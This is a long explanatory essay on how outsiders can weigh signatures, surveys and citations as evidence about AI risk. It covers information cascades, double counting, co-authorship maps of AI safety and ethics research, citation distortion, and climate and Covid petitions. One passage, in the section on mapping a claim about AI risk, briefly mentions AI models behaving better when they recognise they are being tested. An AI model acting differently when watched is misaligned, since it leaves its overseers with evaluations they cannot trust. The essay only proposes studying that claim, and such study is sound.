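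Once a cascade of endorsements has begun, an outsider who knows how cascades work should use a likelihood ratio of 0.49/0.09, or about 5.4, whether three or three thousand researchers have endorsed the claim. Later endorsers add no evidence and are, in Goldman's terms, non-discriminating reflectors. If 101 researchers had decided without seeing one another's choices, the majority would have been right more than 99.99% of the time.

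The 15.5% figure depends on what undecided people do. If they toss a coin, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed, about 24.7% of cascades are wrong, because the second person sometimes joins the first despite having evidence against the claim. So undecided people who stick to their own evidence help everyone who comes later.

Experts who are slightly more accurate than the rest can make a cascade worse if they go first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls such people fashion leaders. If the first researcher is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second always defers to the first, and so does everyone else. The group is then wrong 29% of the time instead of 15.5%. Judges in the ancient Jewish high court avoided this by voting from most junior to most senior. *Pacing the Frontier* lists executives first, which is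 good for publicity but makes it harder to tell whether later signatories were following them.

Cascades are also easy to break, since they rest on so little evidence. In the example with 70% accuracy, one new piece of public evidence against the claim would make the next researcher's decision depend on her own evidence again. If a large group that has agreed for years changes its mind after one modest experiment, its earlier agreement may have been a cascade.

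### Laboratory tests

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt first produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. Later experiments suggest that people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. The economist Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 experiments in 2010 and found that participants were much less likely to make the best choice when it contradicted their own evidence. Many economists concluded that people overrate their private information. *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020) offers the alternative explanation that participants had less to gain from choosing correctly in those cases. Whatever the reason, when people are reluctant to follow others, those who come later can learn more from their choices.

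A new experiment suggests that followers can add something. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, had 606 people guess whether an urn held more red or green balls. The split was six to four, and each person saw one randomly drawn ball per round for 20 rounds. In some groups of eight, people saw everyone's draws, and in others they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. The draws contained all the evidence, so a perfect reasoner would have ignored the guesses, but people who saw them were right about 5% more often. When the numbers of red and green draws were close, 79% of their guesses matched the majority colour, compared with 73% for people who saw only draws.

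Other people's conclusions can therefore help someone who has the same evidence but finds it hard to interpret. Outsiders are often in this position with AI research, because they can download the results of a safety test without understanding them. However, those conclusions help only if people make their mistakes independently, as the participants probably did when adding up colours.

Agranov and colleagues also tested groups whose members saw one another's guesses but only their own draws. These groups did better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When members could also see everyone's draws, the larger groups did better. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since extra people are much more useful if they show their evidence.

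### Why not ask for reasons?

The obvious objection to applying all this to researchers is that they publish experiments, criticise each other's arguments and answer questions. Bikhchandani and colleagues deliberately modelled the least informative case, in which people see only each other's choices. If everyone could also see the evidence behind earlier choices, a large group would eventually settle on the right answer.

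The objection works well for claims about published experiments but less well for petitions, because most signatories give no reasons. Even so, signing a petition isn't purely a matter of following others. Most people signed *Pacing the Frontier* before its list was public, though the organisers may have told them who had already agreed.

Surveys that ask for a probability also reveal more than yes-or-no surveys, because a researcher with slightly more worrying evidence can give a slightly higher number. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that cascades usually don't occur if people can adjust their choices this finely. But adding just one option to "yes" and "no" can make the answers reveal less. Suppose people may answer only 0%, 50% or 100%, and want their answer to be as close as possible to their real estimate. Someone whose evidence is 70% accurate starts out at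 70% or 30%, and both are closer to 50% than to either extreme. The first person therefore answers 50% whatever her evidence is, and so does everyone after her. A yes-or-no question would have revealed what the first two people knew.

The commenter who traced the forecast back to Hassabis writes that when asked for reasons, people often don't answer, or say that they have heard a lot of people saying it. Another commenter on Clarke's post thinks that even accepting a technical explanation can be deference. If a friend gives technical reasons why AI is ten years away, the listener may believe she is responding to the reasons when she is trusting the friend. She may also have heard only the arguments her friend found worth repeating, and none of the replies. The commenter says this is nearly always what happens, which seems too strong. A listener who can find a mistake in the argument, or say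 what would refute it, is doing more than deferring, though one who can't assess the argument has mostly learned that her friend finds it convincing.

### Double counting

Suppose Ann and Ben each start at 50% on a claim, and each finds independent evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves them to 75%. They share their evidence, correctly multiply 3 by 3, and both move to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Carol, who also started at 50%, asks each of them for their opinion, and both say 90%. If she treats these opinions as independent, she multiplies 9 by 9 and reaches odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%. If Ann then treats Carol's confidence as new evidence, she multiplies her own 9 by Carol's 81 and reaches odds of 729 to 1. Everyone has been honest, but nobody has found any further evidence, so the correct answer is still 90%.

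AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level. In 2022, Clarke suspected that many people reported a timeline but few had worked one out themselves. Clarke worried that everyone was treating everyone else's view as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, people would be too confident and too slow to change their minds, and friends who talked a lot would converge on the same date without good reason.

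Double counting is hard to avoid even in a simple game. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, in which four people at a time made a choice after seeing what earlier groups had chosen. Later groups' choices already reflected the earliest ones, so a perfectly rational participant would sometimes have counted a predecessor's choice *against* an option to avoid including it several times. Participants rarely did this, and on average they would have done much better using only their own information.

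### Reporting an independent judgement

The usual proposal is that people should keep their independent judgement separate from their adjusted view and say which one they are giving. This resembles Dellsén's advice for experts, but applies to everyone. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) recommends it partly to prevent information cascades. The idea seems to go back to an earlier blog comment in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for it. In the example, Ann and Ben would each report 75% as their independent judgement, and Carol could correctly combine the two into 90%.

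Aird's independent judgement was that a permanent dystopia could well be more likely than extinction. Few others who had thought about such risks agreed, so Aird moved some way towards the others' view and used the adjusted view to make decisions, but still sometimes reported the original one so that other people could learn from it. For people with no independent judgement to report, Clarke suggests the less demanding step of just saying whom they are deferring to.

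Several commenters on *Independent impressions* doubt that people can keep the two opinions apart. They expect people to repeat a borrowed view until it feels like their own. Writing down an estimate before hearing anyone else's would help, but few people start thinking about AI risk before hearing someone's estimate. Reporting independent impressions could still be worthwhile, since even a partly independent judgement involves less double counting than one fully adjusted for other people's views.

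Another commenter thought people should also *act* on their independent judgements, at least when choosing what to work on. If everyone follows the same adjusted view, too many may prepare for the most popular scenario. Aird partly disagreed, because people have different skills. If Alice thinks problem X matters most but is much better suited to problem Y, which Bob thinks matters most, she may do more good by trusting Bob. An outsider can learn from independent judgements whichever side is right about careers.

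A bigger problem for outsiders is that independent judgements aren't necessarily good. Someone who spends half an hour on a hard question and ignores all the experts will often be wrong, so these judgements are mainly useful to someone who can collect many of them.

### Whom do people defer to on AI timelines?

In October 2022, Clarke and colleagues asked users of two online forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, to rank the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of the 91 respondents.

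The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who had built a well-known model that forecasts AI progress from comparisons with biology. Respondents gave each of these answers at least twice as often as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

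Clarke and colleagues also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. One group contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's model. Someone who named all three people as sources might have been relying largely on one set of assumptions.

The survey supports Clarke's suspicion that a few people had a lot of influence, but not that *all* opinions came from them, since so many respondents named themselves. Respondents may have overreported this, because people on both forums admire independent thinking and there is no clear line between forming a view of one's own and adjusting someone else's. Anyone on the forums could respond, so the 91 respondents may not represent even forum users, let alone AI researchers or people who sign statements. The survey also didn't measure how much weight respondents gave to each source, or whom the less popular sources deferred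 to.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. The results are four years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of whom people defer to now. A new version could ask the same question of the people each respondent defers to, which would show how long the chains of deference are and where they end.

### Weighting people by who trusts them

If an outsider knew who trusted whom, she could try to use this to decide how much each opinion should count. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of the group's opinions, including their own, weighted by how much they trust each person. If trust connects everyone, directly or through others, and people also give some weight to their own opinions, the group converges on a single opinion. That opinion is a weighted average of the ones they started with,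 and each person's weight in that average is their influence.

We calculate a person's influence by multiplying the influence of each person who trusts them by the share of trust that person gives them, then adding up the results. The same share of trust therefore adds more when it comes from someone more influential.

Suppose Ann and Ben admire each other and mostly ignore Carol, while Carol listens to everyone:

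| | Trust in Ann | Trust in Ben | Trust in Carol | Resulting influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45% | 45% | 10% | 41.7% |
| Ben | 45% | 45% | 10% | 41.7% |
| Carol | 25% | 25% | 50% | 16.7% |

Ann and Ben together have five-sixths of the influence. If they both start by putting the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% and Carol puts it at 6%, the group ends up at 26%, compared with a plain average of 22%. If Ann and Ben got their number from the same book, it might be fairer to count them as one person, which gives 18%. The model instead moves the group above the plain average, because people who share a source often trust each other.

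PageRank, the method Google's founders developed to rank web pages, uses almost the same calculation. A page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. In the standard version, each page passes 85% of its score to the pages it links to, and all pages share the remaining 15% equally. Someone could rank researchers this way by treating citations or recommendations as links. If Ann and Ben recommend only each other and Carol recommends both of them, Ann and Ben get 47.5% each and Carol gets 5%. If Ann then recommends Carol too, Carol's score rises to 23%, although nobody has learned anything about how accurate she is.

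The 15% keeps Carol's score from falling to zero, but it doesn't distinguish two people who admire each other because both are excellent from two who share the same mistakes. Such a score is only as good as people's reasons for trusting each other, so it might identify good programmers but not good forecasters of human extinction.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when DeGroot's averaging leads a large group to the truth. They assume that everyone starts with an independent estimate with some random error. As the group grows, everyone's opinion converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero.

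Each person's error enters the final opinion in proportion to their influence. If nobody has much influence, the errors cancel out. But if one person keeps 20% of the influence however large the group becomes, a fifth of that person's error remains. The variance of the group's error is then at least 0.2² = 4% of one person's, so even a million members can't do better than a plain average of 25 independent experts. A small prominent group that keeps a fixed share of the influence causes the same problem, even if no one in it stands out.

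Golub and Jackson also show that whether a group reaches the truth has nothing to do with how quickly it reaches a consensus. Rapid agreement among AI researchers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they have combined their information well.

Averaging opinions can fail more easily when many people start with none, as most newcomers to AI risk presumably do. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), uninformed people take their first opinion from whoever is nearest in the network, so an informed person's weight depends on how many uninformed people are closest to them. The final consensus may reflect only a fraction of what the informed people knew. For instance, if a hundred newcomers join a reading group run by one researcher, that researcher's view could outweigh those of several equally good researchers who don't teach.

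## What do maps of co-authorship and citation show?

Nobody keeps a record of which AI researchers trust one another, but papers list their authors and sources. Several teams have used this information to map research on AI safety.

### Safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers write papers together. AI safety includes work on catastrophic risks, while AI ethics deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

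Roytburg and Miller labelled papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers. They then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. The resulting network had 4,564 authors.

Overall, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined members of the same field, a measure called homophily. It would have been about 51% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. Homophily was 73.5% for links involving a safety author and 68.2% for links involving an ethics author. Both figures are lower than the overall one because a link between the fields counts against each field but only once in the total.

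Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with two kinds of random network. They made one by shuffling the authors' labels while keeping the links, and the other by rewiring the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either.

### Which links enter the 83%?

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This cannot be right under their own definitions, because a network of such authors would have a homophily of 100%. Someone with only safety papers cannot have written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, since their joint paper would have to be both.

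If there were 100 links between the fields, a figure of 73.5% would imply 277 links within safety, and 68.2% would imply 214 within ethics. That would put 491 of 591 links within a field, or 83.1%, which is exactly the overall figure. So the calculation seems to have assigned every author to either safety or ethics, including those the paper elsewhere calls mixed. The paper doesn't explain how it assigned them, which matters a lot because 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed.

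Many of these people may not work in both fields. About 9.5% of the papers were mixed, so an author of five papers would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.905⁵) of having at least one mixed paper even if mixed papers were distributed at random.

Joint papers also inflate homophily, because each one affects both authors' labels. Suppose two people have written three papers each, one of them together, and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. If we label each author by the majority of their papers, the two will get the same label 62.5% of the time, even though neither prefers either field. Shuffling the authors' labels can't reveal this effect. It would be better to shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels. Homophily of 83% would probably still exceed the level expected by chance, but by less.

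### A few people in the middle

The paper's abstract states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The random networks gave similar figures.

| Share of safety–ethics paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
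|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, which would be true whatever they worked on. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the fields extremely fragile, because the figures fall quickly when they remove prominent authors. But the figure for the top 5% fell less in the real network (37 percentage points) than in the versions with shuffled labels (39) or rewired links (59).

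The distances between authors don't show a deep divide either. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so ethics authors were slightly further from one another than from safety authors.

### Who counts as a safety researcher?

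The safety keywords included "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which also appear in papers unrelated to catastrophe. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to reclassify many of the same papers. Of 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, only 27.3% were about keeping highly capable systems from being misaligned, misused or out of control. Most of the others were about the reliability of ordinary systems or about machine learning in general.

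Even Silva's narrower category contains little about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva found at ten conferences, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their map, partly because they are not peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. These are sensible reasons, but researchers who worry about extinction often publish outside the venues the map covers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how these researchers have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. The resulting map includes many people who have no particular view on AI catastrophe and omits many who do.

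### Independence within a field

An outsider who hears a warning from ten safety researchers wants to know how independent they are of one another. The co-authorship gap between safety and ethics doesn't measure this. If a hundred safety researchers never write with anyone in ethics, homophily is 100% whether they are all former students of one professor or belong to twenty teams that have never met.

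Roytburg and Miller's distances between authors are slightly more relevant. They found that 23.6% of pairs of safety authors were connected within five links, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so the safety researchers were a somewhat closer group. But people five links apart may never have heard of each other, and people with no link can still share a source.

If AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely work together, an ethics researcher's support for a safety researcher's claim is probably stronger evidence than a second safety researcher's. Roytburg and Miller note that both communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a pause, although its signatories had very different worries.

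The two fields may also be growing more alike. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from AI companies and institutes. The two sets have grown more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Safety researchers may be taking up ethical topics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may instead be making scientific prose more uniform. Similar wording also doesn't show who influenced whom.

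*What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers. It ranks authors by how many of the shortest paths between other authors run through them. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the highest-ranked group. Most of them had changed employers in mid-career. If people who move take their arguments with them, the staff of two AI companies may not have reached their views independently.

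A map of co-authors would leave out much of what safety researchers share. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the community maintains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It describes an imaginary but realistic student who reads *Superintelligence* with a university group, debates AI on forums, decides to work on AI risk and joins a company that builds language models. She could sign a statement alongside hundreds of people with the same background without having co-authored a paper with any of them.

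Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims. The culture gives a reason to suspect that members' views come from shared sources. But medicine and physics also train newcomers on common texts and reward them for working on approved problems, so a strong culture is not evidence that its members are wrong.

The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to get past shared opinion by asking safety researchers to answer from their own model of the world instead of deferring to others. This probably filters out recently borrowed opinions better than ideas the researchers absorbed as students.

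### Do co-authors sign the same statements?

No study seems to have linked the signatories of AI statements to records of co-authorship, although most of the data is public. There is a precedent in climate science, where *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* traced citations among 224 climate scientists, 224 contrarians and about 50,000 other authors.

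A researcher could start with the signatories that the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute list by name. The institute verifies email addresses, removes duplicates and has staff review each published signature, so the lists should contain few fake signatures. The researcher would then look for each person in a database of publications, using their employer to distinguish people with the same name. The search would miss anonymous signatories and the many company employees who have never published.

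The study would also need people who did not sign. For each signatory, the researcher could choose a few non-signatories with the same specialty, type of employer and number of papers, and check how many of each group's co-authors had signed. Only papers from before the statement should count, because people may meet through a campaign and work together afterwards. Papers with very long author lists should count for less, since a paper with 100 authors creates 4,950 links, many of them between strangers.

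Suppose 24% of researchers who had co-authored with a signatory signed, compared with 8% of similar researchers who had not. Co-authors may have persuaded each other, or they may have worked together because they already agreed. The organisers may also have found signatories by asking earlier ones for names. A list of everyone the organisers approached would help to test this last explanation. Under any of these explanations, an outsider would learn that the signatures were clustered and that there were fewer separate judgements than names.

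### What citations mean

Citations cover far more people than co-authorship does, but each one provides less information. The climate study assumes that citations range from credit to outright dismissal, so citing *Superintelligence* is little evidence that an author agrees with it.

Authors also copy references from other papers without checking them, and the references may be wrong. *MyCites* reports an analysis of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of cases the cited article did not support the claim at all, and in another 11.1% a reader could have interpreted the article differently, even as supporting the opposite claim.

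Researchers sometimes cite work under pressure or as a favour. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* describes cases which suggest that reviewers or editors demanded citations, or that authors traded them. In one case, 73 articles each gave the same author at least 17 citations, and 72 of those articles were in the same journal.

Missing citations can mislead readers without anyone intending it. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a psychologist admits that, in talks over a year or two, they cited three twin studies that agreed and forgot a fourth that contradicted them. The psychologist knew the fourth study well and had collaborated with its authors.

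### Greenberg's map of a medical claim

Such omissions can make a claim look much better supported than it is. The neurologist Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. He worked as follows:

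1. He searched an index of medical papers, found 766 candidates and kept the 242 that discussed β amyloid or closely related molecules in this disease.
2. He copied out every statement about the claim, along with the 675 citations that authors had given in support of these statements. A colleague checked 17% of the papers.
3. He separated papers with original data on patients from reviews, animal or cell experiments and other papers. He also marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.
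4. He linked the papers into a network and calculated which ones had the most authority, much as a search engine ranks web pages.
5. He compared how often authors cited the original data for and against the claim.
6. He simulated a literature without selective citation, by adding the equivalent critical papers wherever an author had made a supportive statement.

The ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. Only four of them contained original data. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the other seven.

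The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each, although nobody had refuted them. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers never cited one of its own critical results. In the simulation without selective citation, five of the six critical papers became authorities too.

Reviews made the imbalance worse. Greenberg counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. About 95% of the chains passed through four reviews by one research group. Chains can multiply without any new evidence. For example, if ten papers each cite all the earlier ones, there are 45 citations but 1,013 chains.

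Some authors also misreported their sources. One paper stated as fact that the protein appears before other damage, but the paper it cited had only suggested that it "may represent early changes". Other papers cited a study as confirmation although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients.

Greenberg ran no experiments, so he did not show that the claim was false. He also had to judge what each statement meant, and another reader might have classified some differently. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern, in which researchers who believed in a type of lung surgery cited one another heavily, while an article questioning the surgery received only two citations.

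### Mapping a claim about AI risk

Greenberg's method needs a specific claim that experiments can support or undermine. One candidate is that AI models behave better when they recognise that someone is testing them.

The search would have to include company reports, preprints and forum posts as well as conference papers. For each statement, the investigator would record which models it covered and whether the author wrote that models *can* behave this way or that they *do*. Experiments on ordinary commercial models would be the original data. Experiments on models that researchers had trained to misbehave would be more like Greenberg's animal studies, because they show that a behavior is possible but not how often it happens.

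The investigator would then check whether authors cited experiments that found no effect as often as those that found one. Unpublished experiments would still be missing, so balanced citations wouldn't prove that the published evidence was representative.

A language model could do much of the first sorting, as in Silva's study. People would still have to check the results, because when Silva's two models gave different answers, a human reader agreed with the main one only 73% of the time. Someone would also have to read the source to find out whether an author had distorted it. A common data format like the one *Micropublications* proposes would let several groups share this work.

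The same investigator could trace a sceptical claim, such as "AI researchers have always promised too much", and check whether its supporters leave out the forecasts that were too cautious.

The claim that AI will cause human extinction would be much harder to map, because there are no original data on it. Its citations would lead back to arguments, forecasts and surveys, so an investigator could not repeat Greenberg's comparison of data for and against a claim. But an investigator could trace citations of the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and count how many authors who cite it as a chance of extinction mention that the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

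## How reliable have signature counts been in other scientific disputes?

Greenberg could compare what authors cited with the patient data behind it. We can similarly check petitions on questions where there is now good evidence about who was right, and climate change is the clearest case.

### The Oregon Petition

In 1998, Arthur Robinson of the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private research group, began collecting signatures from people with science degrees. His petition urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. It also stated that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause "catastrophic heating" in the foreseeable future. By 2013 it had 31,487 signatures, including 9,029 from people with PhDs.

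The organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signatories, or about one in 800. More than 10,000 signatories came from engineering and general science, and about 3,000 from medicine. Pranksters got the names of Charles Darwin and a member of the Spice Girls onto the list for a while.

In 2001, Scientific American took a random sample of 30 of the petition's signatories who claimed a PhD in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Of those, eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, one had died and five never replied. Only three of the eleven had relevant expertise. The magazine estimated that the petition's supporters included about 200 climate researchers, but with such a small sample the true number could easily have been 50 or 500. The petition was therefore some evidence that sceptical climate researchers existed,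 but very poor evidence that they were common.

The number of signatures on the Oregon Petition added almost no evidence against climate science. Millions of Americans have a science degree. If five million people could have signed and 1% of them doubted climate science for any reason, there were 50,000 potential signatories. The petition's organizer, Arthur Robinson, could therefore have collected 31,000 signatures whether or not the doubts were justified, so the signature count has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

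The signatories also shared a source of information. Robinson sent the petition with a supporting letter from a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and an article that he had co-written and formatted like a paper in the Academy's journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the mailing.

### Counting climate experts and papers

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, also started from signed statements, but they checked who the signatories were. They compiled a list of 1,372 researchers who had signed a public statement about climate change or contributed to the 2007 scientific report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They sorted the researchers by whether they were convinced that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and ranked them by publications. They classed only one of the top 50 as unconvinced,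 and he complained that they had misclassified him because of a statement he signed in 1992.

The study left out everyone who had neither signed a statement nor worked on the IPCC report, which is an obvious weakness. Physics Today's *All but 2 percent of top climate scientists* (2010) mentions that some climate scientists doubted the selection criteria. Anderegg and colleagues also assumed that all 619 IPCC contributors were convinced. They support this by pointing out that 117 of the 619 had signed a statement supporting the consensus and only one had signed a statement against it. If the contributors had been evenly split, the convinced ones would have had to be about 117 times as likely to sign as the others to produce these numbers. But Anderegg and colleagues acknowledge that people who rejected the report's main conclusions would probably have left before it came out, so the contributors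 were not a neutral sample either.

A second approach is to count papers instead of people. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers from 1991 to 2011. They found that 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers. According to Skeptical Science, the team's website, 39 of the 2,141 papers rated this way (1.8%) rejected human-caused warming.

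People often quote the 97% without mentioning that it leaves out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. The omission matters less than it seems, because even if 4% of those abstracts had come from papers that rejected human-caused warming, the share endorsing it would still have been about 90%.

The economist Richard Tol made a broader criticism in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, arguing that the sample was unrepresentative and included many irrelevant papers, and that the data were of low quality. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he added that Cook and colleagues had not tested for systematic differences between raters or explained how they kept the raters independent. These are fair questions about the precision of the 97% figure. But *24 errors*, a reply to his critique, quotes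 Tol as having "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

The 2019 study *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* looked up 386 prominent contrarians in a database of climate research and found that 162 of them (42%) had no publications there. The other 224 had published 3,367 papers, compared with 12,665 by 224 mainstream scientists. The study's *Addendum* explains that the mainstream scientists were chosen for having the most citations, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. It also notes that the database search could miss accomplished people in neighbouring fields such as meteorology.

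All these studies measure whether climate scientists agree, and their results are similar enough to settle that question. They don't show that the scientists are right, because in any field, people who accept its main ideas write most of the papers. The case for human-caused warming rests on physics and temperature records, and the studies are useful because they show that the people who know this evidence best find it convincing.

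### The two Covid-19 declarations

In October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was generally available, two groups of scientists published opposing plans for the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed shielding the people most at risk and letting everyone else "live their lives normally to build up immunity to the virus" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*). The John Snow Memorandum called this a "dangerous fallacy" and called for keeping restrictions in place to slow the virus.

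By April 2021, the declaration had a claimed 13,796 signatures from medical and public health scientists, 41,895 from medical practitioners and 764,172 from members of the public. The memorandum listed 3,600 names. But the declaration's website named only 443 of its scientists. People could sign as scientists by ticking a box, and the declaration's signatories included "Mr Banana Rama".

Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility*, set out to test whether the declaration was really a minority view among experts. He compared the original signatories of the two documents:

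| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most cited in their field | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| With a personal Twitter account | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| Median Twitter followers | 0 | 31,600 |

In 2022, John Ioannidis compared the signatories of two opposing statements on COVID-19 policy, the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum. He concluded that many leading scientists had signed each one, and that the memorandum's much larger following on Twitter may have made it look like the dominant view. He also calculated a "Kardashian index" for the signatories who were prominent on Twitter, dividing each person's number of followers by the number expected from their citations.

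The statistician Andrew Gelman (2022), in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians*, made the decisive objection. To find out whether a view is in the minority among experts, one has to measure what experts think, and Ioannidis had measured only how eminent the signatories were. Suppose 10,000 highly cited scientists had an opinion, and 95% of them preferred the memorandum. The declaration's organisers would still have had 500 sympathisers to choose from, and they needed only 21 to produce the figures in the table. (Gelman first took the paper for satire because of the Kardashian index, but his readers talked him out of it.)

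The physician Gorski was much more hostile. He is hardly neutral, since he had already co-written an attack on the declaration with one of the memorandum's signatories. He pointed out that the index makes young scientists look bad because they have had little time to collect citations, and that its inventor says he meant it as a joke. He also argued that Twitter was a poor measure of influence, because the people who wrote the declaration had easy access to the Trump administration and the British government. He thought the memorandum dominated the news because it was closer to the scientific consensus, and he may be right, but he didn't measure that consensus either.

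Ioannidis would accept part of this criticism. He again warns against vote counting and notes that the vast majority of the most influential scientists signed neither document.

His data on the signatories' fields are more useful to an outsider than his citation totals. Of the memorandum's 15 highly cited signatories, 11 had microbiology, virology, epidemiology or public health as one of their two main fields. Only 6 of the declaration's 21 did, and the others included a philosopher and a climate researcher. The classification depends partly on where people publish, so an epidemiologist who writes mostly for heart journals may not be counted as one. Virologists are also not experts on schools or jobs, so the signatories' fields are a reason to favour the memorandum on how the virus would spread, but much weaker evidence about whether the restrictions did more good than harm.

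An outsider at the time could have learned from the two lists that each plan had some serious scientists behind it and that infectious disease specialists were more prominent on one side, but not how many experts supported each plan. The outsider would have learned more from the American Public Health Association and 13 other public health groups, which jointly called the declaration dangerous. Organisations like these don't always consult their members, but they represent an identifiable profession, and joining one takes more than ticking a box.

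Later evidence supports the memorandum on one point, its warning that there was no evidence of lasting immunity after infection. New variants reinfected many people who had recovered. The overall effect of the restrictions is harder to judge. The British public inquiry found that locking down too late in spring 2020 led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, but that lockdown came months before either document. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page also records that the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the inquiry about how it had presented its modelling.

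### Lists that failed and a list that was right

The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 claimed to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, it listed 105 signatories, many of whom worked in unrelated fields, and 12 of them denied signing it. Even a list this short can contain errors, so an outsider has good reason to check a few names before relying on any list.

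Large numbers of signatories can also be right. In 2000, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, had been supporting people who denied it. The organisers required a PhD or a medical degree and asked employees of commercial companies not to sign.

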